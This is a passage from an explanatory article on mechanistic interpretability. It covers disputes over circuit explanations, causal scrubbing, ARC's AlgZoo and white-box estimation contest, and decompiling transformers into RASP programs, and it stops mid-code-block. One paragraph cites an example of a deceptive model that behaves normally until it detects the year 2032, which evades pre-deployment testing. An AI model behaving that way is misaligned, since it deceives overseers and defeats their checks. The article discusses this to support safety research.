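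Goldstein's four neurons have been shown only to reproduce the network's answers when everything else is removed. This is the weaker kind of test, because the intact network may not depend on them. Replacing their activity in the intact network would show whether they are special or just one of many sets that can reproduce the answers.

Researchers have found the same ambiguity in language models. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for circuits that complete the sentences about Mary and John, and penalized each new circuit for reusing connections from earlier ones. Two of the circuits they found, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, shared only 96. Each chose the right name every time when it ran without the rest of the network. The network needed both, because deleting either one reduced its accuracy to about 46 percent, close to chance. Chen and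 colleagues went on to find 20 good circuits. One had just three connections, and they could still find a good circuit after removing any one of the three.

Two circuits made of different parts may work the same way. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models for the task of continuing a repeated sequence, using common words for some circuits and rare words for others. The circuits were less specialized than they looked, because connections found only in the circuit for one range of word frequencies also helped on the others. In all but the smallest model, a shared core recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. To check that the method could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to follow two distinct rules, and the method told the two apart.

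*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports the opposite for its own circuits, which were not interchangeable. Researchers therefore have to test case by case whether two circuits are the same mechanism. The fact that one account of Casper's transformer uses directions and the other uses neurons does not by itself mean that they disagree.

### The dispute over shuffles

In a dispute over another small network, two explanations were each partly right. Given any two of the 120 possible shuffles of five cards, the network has to give the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing one after the other. Addition on a clock face is the same kind of problem, with rotations instead of shuffles. Mathematicians call such systems groups.

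Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network turns each shuffle *a* into a matrix $\rho(a)$, multiplies the two matrices, and gives each candidate answer *c* the score

$$\mathrm{tr}\big(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c)^{-1}\big)$$

The trace, tr, is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. It is largest when *c* is the right answer, because the three matrices then multiply to the identity. For clock addition, the formula reduces to the cosine waves that Nanda's team had found. The evidence for this explanation seemed strong. Two such traces, one from 4 × 4 matrices and one from single numbers that are 1 or −1, accounted for 84.8 percent of the variation in the network's scores. Keeping only those two reduced the network's loss by 70 percent, and removing the parts that should matter under this explanation destroyed its performance.

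Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the setup and came to a different conclusion. They found no sign that the network multiplied matrices, except in the trivial case of single numbers. Their neurons instead tracked sets of related shuffles called cosets, such as all the shuffles that take a given card to a given place. If the first shuffle takes the card in place 1 to place *i*, and the second takes the card in place *j* to place 5, one neuron receives $v_i-v_j$, where the five values of *v* are 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. The result is zero only if *i* and *j* are equal, which is exactly when the two shuffles together take the card from place 1 to place 5. A ReLU turns negative values into zero, so a second neuron with the signs reversed is needed to detect them. With one such detector for each of the 25 combinations of starting place and destination,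 the network can identify the combined shuffle.

To test this, Stander and colleagues replaced ReLU with the absolute value, so that each neuron responds to both positive and negative inputs. The network's loss fell, which the matrix account did not predict. They also pointed out that most of the earlier evidence fitted their account equally well. For the 4 × 4 matrices, for example, the trace equals the number of cards that a shuffle leaves in place, minus 1. Counting the cards that two shuffles send to the same place therefore gives the same scores as multiplying matrices, apart from the constant.

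Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, showed how the two accounts fit together. The 4 × 4 matrices act on a space that contains five evenly spaced vectors, one per card, and the matrix for a shuffle permutes them. A neuron computes how far one of these vectors, after the shuffle has moved it, points in some fixed direction. This value is a weighted sum of the matrix's entries, as Chughtai and colleagues had found, and it has only five possible values, depending on where one card went, as Stander and colleagues had found. Both teams had described individual neurons correctly but had missed how the neurons combine. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues also explained why networks learn these matrices more often than another set of 4 × 4 matrices. The more common set needs only 5 vectors and 25 neurons, while the other needs at least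 10 vectors and 100 neurons.

Wu and colleagues devised a stricter check than ablation. Their program uses an explanation to build an idealized version of the network, calculates how far the real weights can depart from it, and guarantees a minimum accuracy without trying every input. They ran it on 100 trained networks. With their own explanation, it guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 networks and close to 0 percent for about half. When they inspected the networks with low guarantees, they found that many worked differently from the explanation. With the coset explanation, the guarantee was 0 percent for every network. This does not refute the coset explanation, because the program assumes the worst case for anything an explanation leaves unspecified, but it shows that the coset explanation leaves out a lot.

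Wu and colleagues also repeated the interventions that had made Stander and colleagues confident in the coset explanation, this time on a network for which that explanation was known to be false. The results again favored it, so these interventions can support the explanation even when it is wrong. Everyone in this dispute knew the task in advance and had a well-developed mathematical theory of it. A solver in a blind challenge has neither, and so has more reason to doubt an explanation that passes a few ablations.

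### What each test can rule out

An ablation can show that a network doesn't need a certain part, if the answers stay the same without it, or that the part matters, if the answers change and the replacement value is a reasonable one. It can't show what the part computes. The choice of replacement can also change the result. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports a case in which setting neurons to zero and resampling them led to opposite conclusions about the same neurons. Goldstein set everything outside his four neurons to zero, so his 98.7 percent result needs to be checked with resampling.

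Causal scrubbing is a more demanding test. If an explanation permits a swap that changes the network's behavior, some part of the explanation is wrong or incomplete. Passing the test is less conclusive than failing it because, as a commenter wrote under *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, "False hypotheses can make true predictions".

The post gives a simple example in which the correct labels are the XOR of two bits, but the network outputs only the first bit, so it is right half the time. One false explanation is that the network outputs the second bit. This explanation allows random changes to the first bit, which spoil some correct answers and fix equally many wrong ones, so the average error stays at one half and the false explanation gets a perfect score.

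Measuring agreement with the network's own answers, instead of with the correct labels, prevents this. In the example, the altered network would agree with the original only half the time. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn seem to have measured agreement this way, and a network that is right on 98.6 percent of pairs makes too few errors for much cancellation anyway.

Other objections are harder to answer. An explanation in which every part of the network is important permits no swaps, so it passes automatically. If an explanation is only "this part sorts the list", it passes whichever sorting method the part uses. A commenter on *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* pointed out that the test can distinguish two sorting methods if the explanation includes the intermediate steps, so this is a weakness of vague explanations more than of the test. Redwood Research described a subtler problem with networks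 that have a shortcut and another part that suppresses the shortcut where it would fail. On data where the shortcut always works, the suppressing part only does harm, so an explanation that leaves it out can score too well. The team suggested letting an adversary add detail to an explanation where it would change the score most.

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's causal scrubbing test covered only the steps after attention, where their account and Goldstein's mostly agree. It did not test their claim about attention, which Goldstein's experiments later contradicted. This answers Goldstein's worry that, if his account was right and theirs wrong, causal scrubbing had failed to catch the error. His own account has not been tested with causal scrubbing, which would require stating which activations are interchangeable. For example, a right-0 neuron's activity on one pair might be replaced with its activity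 on any other pair that lies equally far past a switch.

Averages can hide failures in all of these tests. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024), uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso looked for the worst cases of three published circuits. For each circuit, they combined 1,000 inputs with 1,000 others that supplied the replacement activity, and measured how far the circuit's predictions departed from the full network's. The circuit for sentences about two people and a gift did badly on some ordinary inputs, often ones that mentioned a kiss or a necklace, possibly because other parts of the network become active in romantic contexts. A circuit for completing descriptions of computer code sometimes predicted a word that appeared only in the replacement input. A third circuit, which completes a range of years with a later year, gave the same top answer as the network even in its ten worst cases.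 The researchers mixed inputs more freely than the original studies had, which made this a harsher test.

For Casper's transformer, an explanation that failed only on the nine rows that two steady filters cannot reproduce would get about 0.3 percent of the answers wrong, which would barely lower its average score. Separate scores for each of the six row patterns, and for pairs next to a switch, would show much more about where the two accounts fail.

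Goldstein relied instead on his hand-built transformer, which follows Casper's rule by painting rows. It shows that a transformer can work this way, but not that Casper's does. He used left-1 neurons in place of all-1 neurons, so more than one set of neurons can produce the same table. Swapping hand-built parts into Casper's network would be a better test, especially if the combined network also reproduced the original's mistakes. Even then, the hand-built parts might reach the same outputs as the originals by different steps.

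Hand-built networks could also help to compare the two accounts directly. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, call two explanations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Their method tests whether two networks share an explanation without saying what it is. It makes variants of each network by altering parts that do not affect the task. It then checks, for each network, whether its internal activity is more like that of its own variant or that of the other network. If *s* is the number of times a network is closer to its own variant over *n* rounds, with two comparisons per round, the score is

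$$1-\left|\frac{s}{n}-1\right|$$

If the networks work the same way, each comparison is a coin toss, *s* is about equal to *n*, and the score is close to 1. If each network is always closer to its own variant, *s* is 2*n* and the score is 0.

Sun and Toneva tried this on six hand-written methods for checking whether ten numbers are the numbers from 1 to 10 in some order. Four methods sort the list and two count duplicates. Using the technique behind InterpBench, they trained 100 networks to follow each method. Pairs of networks that followed the same method scored high. Pairs that followed different sorting methods averaged 0.43, and pairs of a sorting network and a counting network averaged 0.01. The comparison also separated two families of language models that earlier researchers had found to complete the sentences about Mary and John with different circuits. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92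 within the families and 0.13 between them.

A researcher could train one set of networks to use two filters and an AND, train another to paint rows with right-1 neurons, and score Casper's transformer against both. This method requires knowing which parts of each network are irrelevant to the task, and the two explanations of Casper's transformer differ on whether some parts are irrelevant, including most of the variation in attention. The researcher would therefore have to run the attention experiment first.

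## Knowing the rule without understanding the network

Goldstein and the earlier solvers could test their explanations of Casper's transformer but had no way to tell when one was complete. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks released in January 2026, comes with a demanding standard for completeness.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical work on AI alignment, trained each network on a simple task, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 weights. ARC published the tasks along with the networks, so the rules are already known, unlike in a hidden-rule challenge. The aim is to explain why the trained weights follow them. At the time of the release, the largest network that ARC's researchers thought they more or less fully understood had 32 weights. They had put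 a lot of work into understanding one with 432 and failed.

ARC thinks the field has put too little effort into fully understanding slightly complex models, compared with partly understanding enormous ones. Large language models can easily do the AlgZoo tasks, so anyone who hopes to understand such a model completely should first be able to fully understand a network with a few hundred weights.

### Predicting accuracy from the weights

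For ARC, explaining why a network performs well means deducing from its weights how well it performs. The result is called a mechanistic estimate. The usual method, running the network on random inputs and counting the correct answers, measures accuracy well but doesn't explain it. Not every mechanistic estimate is informative either. If a network has to choose one of ten positions, someone can make a very crude deduction from its structure, without looking at the weights, that its accuracy is 10 percent.

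ARC grades these estimates in two ways. One is to compare their squared error with that of random sampling for the same amount of computation. If a network's true accuracy is $p$, the expected squared error after $N$ random inputs is

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{N}$$

The 432-parameter network is right 95.3 percent of the time, so testing it on 10,000 sampled inputs typically measures its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. Each run takes fewer than 3,000 multiplications, and a laptop can do all 10,000 in a fraction of a second. Sampling is therefore much harder to beat than it sounds, because a mechanistic estimate has to be as accurate with as little computation.

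A single estimate of accuracy might be close by luck, so ARC suggests adding enough noise to the weights to change the accuracy noticeably, and averaging the estimate's squared error over many noisy versions of the network. Somebody who answered "95.3 percent" every time would do badly on this test.

In *Competing with sampling*, Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues (2025) explain why ARC made outperforming random sampling its goal. They also introduce the matching sampling principle, which is roughly the conjecture that for any computation on random inputs, some mechanistic method does at least as well as sampling on any budget, if given suitable advice about the computation's structure.

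ARC had hoped that a stronger conjecture was true, namely that a mechanistic method could always keep its squared error finite when added up over all sample sizes. Sampling's total is infinite, because its squared error falls in proportion to $1/N$ and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that keep the total finite for several kinds of problem, such as estimating what fraction of assignments satisfy a random logical formula. But an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to the general claim. The original principle, which requires only matching sampling's error, remains a conjecture.

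### Counting surprise

ARC's other measure, surprise accounting, is meant to capture full understanding. An event with probability $p$ carries $-\log_2 p$ bits of surprise. Learning whether a weight is positive or negative carries one bit if both were equally likely. Finding that two numbers agree to within one part in 2,048 carries 11 bits, because 2,048 is $2^{11}$.

The total is the surprise of every check the explanation makes on the weights, plus how surprising the network's actual accuracy still is after all the checks. ARC counts a network as fully understood if this total is no larger than the number of bits of optimization that went into selecting the network. For example, picking the best of $2^{20}$ random networks would supply 20 bits.

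The idea is that training made the weights special, so if an explanation needs more coincidences than training could have arranged, some of them must have a common cause that the explanation leaves out. For instance, a researcher could check the network in a million separate regions of the input space and find it correct in every one. This would establish that the network is accurate, but a million successes would be very unlikely without a common cause, which the checks don't identify.

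It's hard to say how many bits of optimization a real training run supplied. The weights' size in memory is a loose upper limit. For example, ten 32-bit weights take up 320 bits. In practice, ARC has to judge whether a total is plausible.

### Ten parameters

The network that ARC understands best reads two numbers and gives the position of the second-largest, which is just the smaller one. It is a recurrent neural network, meaning that it reads its input one number at a time and updates a list of activations, called the hidden state, after each. If $x_t$ is the number that it reads at step $t$, counting from 0, and $h_t$ is the hidden state before that step, then

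$$h_0=0,\qquad h_{t+1}=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W^{hh}h_t+W^{hi}x_t\big),\qquad \text{scores}=W^{oh}h_n$$

where $n$ is the length of the list. The highest score gives the answer. A network with $d$ neurons has $d+d^2+nd$ weights, which comes to 10 for two neurons and two numbers.

ARC's researchers used what they learned from the trained weights to build a perfect version by hand, in which every weight is 1 or −1. If $u$ and $v$ are the activations of its two neurons, reading a number $x$ replaces them with

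$$u'=\mathrm{ReLU}(x-u+v),\qquad v'=\mathrm{ReLU}(u-v-x)$$

After the last number, the scores for the two positions are $u-v$ and $v-u$.

When the input is (3, 1), the first number gives (3, −3) because both neurons start at zero, and ReLU turns this into the hidden state (3, 0). At the next step, the sums are 1 − 3 + 0 = −2 and 3 − 0 − 1 = 2. ReLU turns these into (0, 2), and the scores are then (−2, 2). The second score is higher, so the answer is position 1 (counting from 0), where the smaller number is.

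It works for every pair. After the first step, the two neurons hold $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_0)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_0)$, and their difference is $x_0$. After the second step, they hold $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_0)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_0-x_1)$. The scores are therefore $x_1-x_0$ and $x_0-x_1$, and the first score is higher exactly when the first number is smaller.

The trained network works the same way, but its weights are less tidy. ARC first rescaled its neurons so that the input weights became exactly 1 and −1, which does not change what the network computes. Its logit difference has the form $a_0x_0-a_1x_1$, with positive $a_0$ and $a_1$ that take different values in six wedge-shaped regions of the plane. In four of the regions, only one neuron is active at the end, and the answer is always right. In the other two, which contain the line where the numbers are equal, both neurons are active, and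 the network is accurate only if $a_0$ and $a_1$ are nearly the same. They match to within about one part in 2,048.

The network makes mistakes only between the line $x_0=x_1$ and the line $a_0x_0=a_1x_1$. The angle between these lines is about half of 1/2,048 of a radian, and the gap appears on both sides of the origin, so the mistakes cover about 1/2,048 of a radian in all. A full circle is $2\pi$ radians, and random pairs of the kind ARC uses are equally likely to lie in any direction. The error rate is therefore about

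$$\frac{1}{2\pi\times 2{,}048}\approx\frac{1}{13{,}000}$$

This is very close to the measured rate. Computing it took a handful of operations, while sampling would take tens of thousands of runs to produce more than a few mistakes.

For the surprise count, ARC checked the signs of all ten weights and whether each of the four entries in $W^{hh}$ was larger than 1 in absolute value, which took 14 bits. Checking which of $a_0$ and $a_1$ was larger in four regions took 4 bits, and the two close matches took 11 bits each. The total is 14 + 4 + 22 = 40 bits, with almost no surprise left over because the calculation is nearly exact. The count is approximate, and 36 bits would be enough because the four comparisons follow from the first 14 checks. Training probably had to push $a_0$ and $a_1$ together, so ARC thinks 40 bits plausibly matches the optimization that went into the network.

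This method mostly uses brute force, finding all the regions and checking them one by one. The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps, so on a longer list the surprise would soon exceed the size of the weights, and the method would take more computation than sampling.

### From 32 parameters to 432

The next network has four neurons and 32 parameters, reads three numbers, and is right 98.5 percent of the time. ARC's researchers found that parts of it were approximately symmetrical, so one calculation could stand in for several. They made two estimates of its accuracy, using different symmetries and different amounts of computation, and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. They are less sure that they fully understand this network, though they could again build a better one by hand, with 99.99 percent accuracy.

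The 432-parameter network has 16 neurons and reads ten numbers. Checking regions is hopeless here, so ARC's researchers looked for neurons with a recognizable job, as Heimersheim and Hobbhahn had done in Casper's image network. They started with neurons 2 and 4, which receive almost nothing from the other 14. If $a_t$ and $b_t$ are the activations of these two neurons after $t$ numbers, and we round their weights to whole numbers, then

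$$a_{t+1}=\mathrm{ReLU}(a_t+b_t),\qquad b_{t+1}=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_t-a_t-b_t)$$

Call their sum $m_t$. It is never negative, so the first equation just says $a_{t+1}=m_t$. For the second we can use the identity $\mathrm{ReLU}(p-q)=\max(p,q)-q$, which gives $b_{t+1}=\max(x_t,m_t)-m_t$. Adding the two gives

$$m_{t+1}=\max(x_t,m_t)$$

The sum starts at zero, so it is always the largest number so far, or zero if all of them have been negative. Neuron 2 holds the maximum before the latest number arrived, and neuron 4 holds how much that number raised it.

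Neuron 6 subtracts the latest number from neuron 2's previous activation and applies ReLU. By the same identity, the result is the largest number so far, ignoring the one just before the latest, minus the latest. On the list 2, 5, 1, 4 the three neurons do the following:

| Number read | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Sum of 2 and 4 | Neuron 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
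| 1 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 1 |

When the network reads the 1, neuron 6 ignores the 5, so the largest number is 2, and 2 − 1 = 1. When it reads the 4, neuron 6 ignores the 1 instead, and 5 − 4 = 1.

Neuron 7 does the same without ignoring any number, and neuron 1 combines the other four to ignore the number two places before the latest. These maximums are useful because leaving out a number changes the maximum only if that number was the largest, in which case the new maximum is the second-largest number. ARC's researchers extended the pattern into a hand-built network that computes all ten maximums with one number left out. It has 22 neurons and is right 99 percent of the time, compared with 95.3 percent for the trained network.

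The hand-built network shows that ARC's researchers know a good way to do the task with this kind of network, but it does not explain how the trained network does it with only 16 neurons. They have not matched most of the trained neurons to hand-built ones, and most of the 11 that remain unexplained have many strong connections, so they cannot be separated into small groups. The explained neurons also follow the formulas only approximately. The errors grow as neurons build on one another, and nobody has worked out how much they reduce the accuracy. ARC concluded that its partial understanding did not yield an adequate estimate, and publicly challenged others to estimate this network's accuracy from its weights as efficiently as sampling does. It said that success on this or most of the other larger AlgZoo networks would be a major research breakthrough.

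At least two readers tried. One found that four neurons, including three of those above, depended on the largest number so far, the second-largest, and how long ago the largest had arrived, which agrees with ARC's description. Neuron 6, for example, switches from the largest number to the second-largest exactly when the largest arrived one step before the latest number.

The other reader found that disabling almost any neuron badly damaged the network, whereas more than half of the neurons in the main layer of Casper's image network did nothing useful. When this reader set every number in the list to zero except the two largest, the accuracy rose to 100 percent. The pattern of active neurons was quite stable for these simplified lists, so the reader could replace the network with a series of linear steps and analyze them with ordinary algebra. This is progress in understanding how the network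 gets answers right. But the network makes no mistakes on the simplified lists, so an estimate based on them alone would miss the 4.7 percent error rate it is supposed to predict. The other eight numbers must cause those errors, and a mechanistic estimate would have to deduce their effect from the weights.

### A contest on random networks

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since worked mainly on untrained networks. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026) explains that good estimates for trained networks are hard to design, even when the networks are tiny. ARC is betting that researchers can first learn to make good estimates for networks with random weights, then adapt the methods to each step of training.

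Contestants receive the weights of such a network and must estimate each final neuron's average activation over random inputs, within a limited computing budget. According to AIcrowd, which runs the contest with ARC, the score is the squared error multiplied by the share of the budget used, down to a minimum. Lower scores are better. Contestants may use any method, including sampling, though ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling.

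The main alternative to sampling is to calculate how averages pass through the layers. If the weighted sum entering a neuron is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, its average output after ReLU is $\sigma/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about $0.4\sigma$. This formula is exact in the first layer, but the sums in later layers are not quite normal because ReLU has set negative values in the preceding layer to zero. Better methods therefore also track how the neurons vary together and how lopsided their distributions are, using statistics called cumulants.

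The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) reports that this approach beat sampling on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons. In some cases, it reached the same squared error with less than a hundredth of the computation. But it broke down as networks got deeper, because each layer's approximations feed into the next layer's.

Phase 1 of the contest used networks with 32 layers of 256 neurons, and sampling did better than ARC had hoped. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* acknowledges that the best methods tended to be variations of sampling. One contestant's write-up, *Variance reduction beats closure refinement*, describes a sampler that scored 23 times better than the same contestant's analytic method. Many of the leading entries chose inputs to cover all directions as evenly as possible, rather than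 simply drawing them at random, and skipped neurons that hardly ever fired. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), a survey written with the help of a language model, reports that one of the most advanced mechanistic estimators had about eight times the squared error of this kind of structured sampling.

For Phase 2, the organizers switched to 16 layers of 1,024 neurons to make the mechanistic methods more competitive. Wider layers help because a sum of more terms is usually closer to normal, and fewer layers leave less room for errors to build up. Mechanistic methods then overtook sampling. 504aldo's *Everything we tried* describes an estimator that ranked about tenth on the public leaderboard in September and scored roughly 200 times better than pure sampling. Mechanistic estimates can therefore win by a wide margin, but the organizers changed the networks to help them, so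 the result is weak evidence about which approach is better in general. Final rankings depend on a re-run with unseen networks, and neither phase's results seem to have come out by early December.

The same entry also includes an estimate that improved without anyone understanding more. One step in 504aldo's method needs a fourth-order statistic that takes too much computation to calculate. 504aldo noticed that most of it was roughly proportional to the covariances, which the program already had, and replaced it with the covariances times one fitted constant per layer. That halved the score. 504aldo calls the reason for the proportionality an open question. Claude, which wrote all the code under 504aldo's direction, offered an explanation, but nobody has validated it.

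The Alignment Research Center (ARC) seems aware of the problem. Its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* set up separate prizes for the methods that most improve understanding, and list heavy sampling, fine-tuned constants and opaque code as things that interest ARC less. These prizes are discretionary, so people still have to judge what counts as insight, even though the contest has a precise numerical score.

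### Guarantees in place of estimates

A compact proof also uses an explanation to produce a number, but this number is a guaranteed minimum accuracy for the network. A computer can check the proof with much less work than running the network on every input. A better explanation lets a short proof guarantee a higher accuracy. The program that Wu, Jaburi and colleagues applied to their card-shuffling networks produced such guarantees.

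A proof has to assume that the unexplained parts of a network do as much harm as possible, which is why the coset explanation did so badly. An estimate can assume that small unexplained errors mostly cancel out. This makes it better suited to something like the 432-parameter network, whose weights are only roughly the whole numbers in the formulas. But an estimate can be wrong, so researchers have to test the method on many networks before relying on it. ARC's analysis of the ten-parameter network is unusual in that most of it is a proof and the rest is a calculation accurate enough to need no sampling.

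### More than most people need

One could object that this is much more than most uses of interpretability require. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn recovered Casper's image rule without explaining the convolutional layers, so they could not have deduced the network's accuracy from its weights. They passed a causal scrubbing test, which has limits but was enough to support their claims. Likewise, someone looking for a trojan needs to understand only the trojan, not the rest of the network.

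Partial knowledge of the 432-parameter network is useful in the same way. The running maximum starts at zero, so the five explained neurons do not record which of several negative numbers is largest. If fewer than two of the ten numbers are positive, as in about 1 percent of random lists (11 in 1,024), the second-largest is negative and these neurons have no record of it. Unless the other 11 neurons compensate, the network should do badly on those lists, and running it on some of them would test this in a minute. Making and testing this prediction does not require an estimate of overall accuracy, which sampling provides quickly and reliably.

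ARC would reply that sampling fails in the cases it cares about most. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a deceptive model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Tests before then might never trigger the bad behavior. Even a failure that occurs on one in a billion ordinary inputs would take about a billion runs to observe. Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, describes how ARC hopes to deal with this without needing to see a single example of the failure. Researchers would detect structure as training adds it to a model, use it as advice for a mechanistic estimator of the probability of catastrophic failure, and train the model to reduce that estimate.

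For this purpose, a partial explanation may be no help, because the failure could come from the part left out. ARC's demand for completeness is reasonable here, and the objection applies mainly to using the same standard for everything else. But the plan is still a long way from working on trained models. When ARC released AlgZoo, it had matched sampling only on trained networks with a few dozen weights, and the contest's much larger networks were untrained.

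People might not learn what they want to know from a successful estimate, either. An algorithm could use a network's weights to correctly estimate the chance of disaster at one in a billion, through a calculation that no human could follow. The number would be valuable, but a solver in Casper's challenge would be no closer to writing down the rule. ARC accepts this, and describes its approach as ambitious and mechanistic, "but perhaps not as 'interpretability'".

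## Extracting programs from transformers automatically

ARC's methods use a network's weights to calculate a number. Other researchers have written software that translates the weights into a program, which is closer to what Casper asked for. If such software worked on every transformer, a solver could run it on the network and read the mechanism from the resulting program.

The most successful method so far comes from *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (ICML 2026), in which Huang, Bakalova and colleagues converted small transformers into RASP programs that are often only a few lines long. As far as they know, nobody had previously done this with ordinarily trained transformers.

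### Earlier routes from weights to code

Tracr compiles RASP programs into transformers. In a 2023 master's thesis, William Baker tried to train another network to do the reverse, and Langosco, Baker and colleagues followed in 2024. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) describe the decompiler mentioned earlier in more detail. It had about a thousand times as many weights as the networks it decompiled. They also warn that even a short RASP program can take a person several minutes to understand.

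In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) designed a modified transformer that researchers can train by gradient descent and then convert automatically into a readable program. This helps people who can choose their network's design, but not someone who is given an ordinary transformer.

In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) translated recurrent networks into Python. For each task, they searched for the smallest network that solved it perfectly, then looked at the hidden states it passed through. If the inputs are bits or whole numbers, these states often form clusters. A network that adds binary numbers had four clusters, which encode two bits, the output digit and the carry. Hidden values can also lie on a grid. For example, 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 are all 0.2 plus a multiple of 1.5, so the software can replace them with 1, 2, 4 and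 5. The software then tabulates how the network updates its state, using these bits or whole numbers, and searches for a short formula that reproduces the table.

The method produced a perfectly accurate program for 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, given only examples of inputs and outputs, solved 30, including 11 that the method did not solve, but failed on 13 that the method solved. Casper's challenges lacked this kind of black-box baseline, though a current language model would probably do much better than GPT-4 Turbo. The count of 32 also depends on the choice of tasks. Michaud and colleagues wrote the list themselves, favored functions they expected their networks to learn easily, and dropped every task on which training did not reach perfect accuracy.

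### Rewriting a transformer as a program

The residual stream is hard to read because it adds up the contributions of all the layers. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues separate these contributions into their own variables and describe each one in terms of the input's symbols and their positions.

Their programs start with two variables. At each position, `token` is a list with one entry per possible symbol, equal to 1 for the symbol at that position and 0 for all others. The variable `pos` records the position in the same way. Four operations build everything else:

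- `select` scores pairs of positions. The score that position *i* gives to position *s* is $q(i)^\top A\,k(s)$, where *q* and *k* are variables and *A* is a table with a score for each combination of their entries.
- `aggregate` turns the scores into proportions that add up to 1, and uses them to average a variable over the current position and all earlier ones. Together, `select` and `aggregate` do the work of an attention head.
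- An element-wise operation applies a function at each position separately, as an MLP layer does.
- `project` multiplies a variable by a table to give each possible output a score. The program adds up these scores, and the highest one wins.

The tables come directly from the weights. If a head compares symbols with symbols, its table is $A=E^\top Q^\top K E$, where *E* is the embedding and *Q* and *K* are the matrices the head uses to compare positions. With a 26-letter alphabet, the table is 26 by 26, however many numbers the stream contains, so a person can look up how strongly the network attends from a *b* to an *r*.

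One part of the usual transformer gets in the way. Layer normalization rescales the stream before each step by subtracting the average of its entries and dividing by their standard deviation. Every contribution affects the standard deviation, so nobody can follow one contribution separately from the rest. The method therefore assumes that a constant can take the place of the division:

$$\frac{x-\bar x}{\sqrt{\sigma^2(x)+\epsilon}}\,\gamma+\beta\;\;\Rightarrow\;\;(x-\bar x)\,\gamma'+\beta$$

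On the left, $\bar x$ and $\sigma^2(x)$ are the mean and variance of the stream's entries, $\epsilon$ is a small constant, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are trained weights. On the right, $\gamma'$ is a constant that the researchers fit to the network. Baroni, Heimersheim and colleagues found in 2025 that language models can be fine-tuned to satisfy this assumption with little loss of performance. If the assumption holds, the program provably gives the same outputs as the network.

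But the program can be millions of lines long. A transformer with one layer becomes 13 lines if it has one head and 56 if it has four. With four heads, each layer multiplies the number of variables by ten, because every head makes a new version of every existing variable, and splitting the MLP into one function per variable then doubles the total. Four layers take the count from 2 to 20,000. Each head also compares every variable with every other, so the fourth layer, which starts with 2,000 variables, needs 4 × 2,000², or 16 million, `select` lines. The whole four-layer program has 16,201,616 lines.

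### Cutting the program down

The second step removes whatever has little effect on the output. Each connection in the network gets an adjustable gate, and the software trains all the gates together to minimize

$$\text{difference from the original output}\;+\;\lambda\times\text{number of connections kept}$$

When a gate closes, a constant vector replaces the connection's activity. The software also trains this vector to do as little damage as possible. It avoids writing out 16 million lines by first pruning connections between whole heads and MLP layers, then individual routes through the remaining connections, and finally individual comparisons.

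Next, the software tries to replace the remaining tables and functions with simple ones, called primitives, from a library. One primitive table matches identical symbols, another picks out the previous position, and a primitive function keeps only the largest entry of a list. If no primitive works for a table, the software keeps the learned table but pushes its entries toward zero and whole numbers. For an MLP function with no matching primitive, it shows sample inputs and outputs for a person to interpret.

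The researchers repeat the pruning with different values of $\lambda$ and keep the shortest program with a match accuracy of at least 90 percent. An input counts as a match only if the program agrees with the network at every position where the task requires an output. On a task that copies 100 symbols, a program that differs from the network on one symbol in a thousand would only just pass. The threshold is far more lenient on tasks with a single answer, where a program can differ from the network on one input in ten and still pass.

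### Finding the most frequent letter

In one task, the network reads a start marker, some letters and a separator, and has to output the most frequent letter. The 56-line program and the 16,201,616-line program both shrink to the same three lines. Without an option that handles the markers, they are:

```
a1 = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
logits1 = project(inp=a1, op=(inp==out))
prediction = softmax(logits1)
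```

Suppose the letters are *o*, *b*, *r*, *o*. The empty brackets in the first line mean there are no scores, so every position has equal weight and `a1` holds each symbol's share of the input so far. At the separator, the input so far has six symbols, including the two markers, so *o* has a share of 2/6 and *b* and *r* have 1/6 each. The second line multiplies each letter's share by 10,000 to get its output score, which is about 3,333 for *o* and 1,667 for each of the other two. The omitted option gives the markers a score of zero. The last line converts the scores to probabilities, and *o* has the highest.

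Huang, Bakalova and colleagues also trained ten one-layer networks on this task, varying only the random starting weights. After pruning, the ten networks used seven different sets of connections, but all gave the same program.

### Copying a string

In another task, the network copies a string in which no symbol occurs twice. Again without the options for markers, the extracted program is:

```
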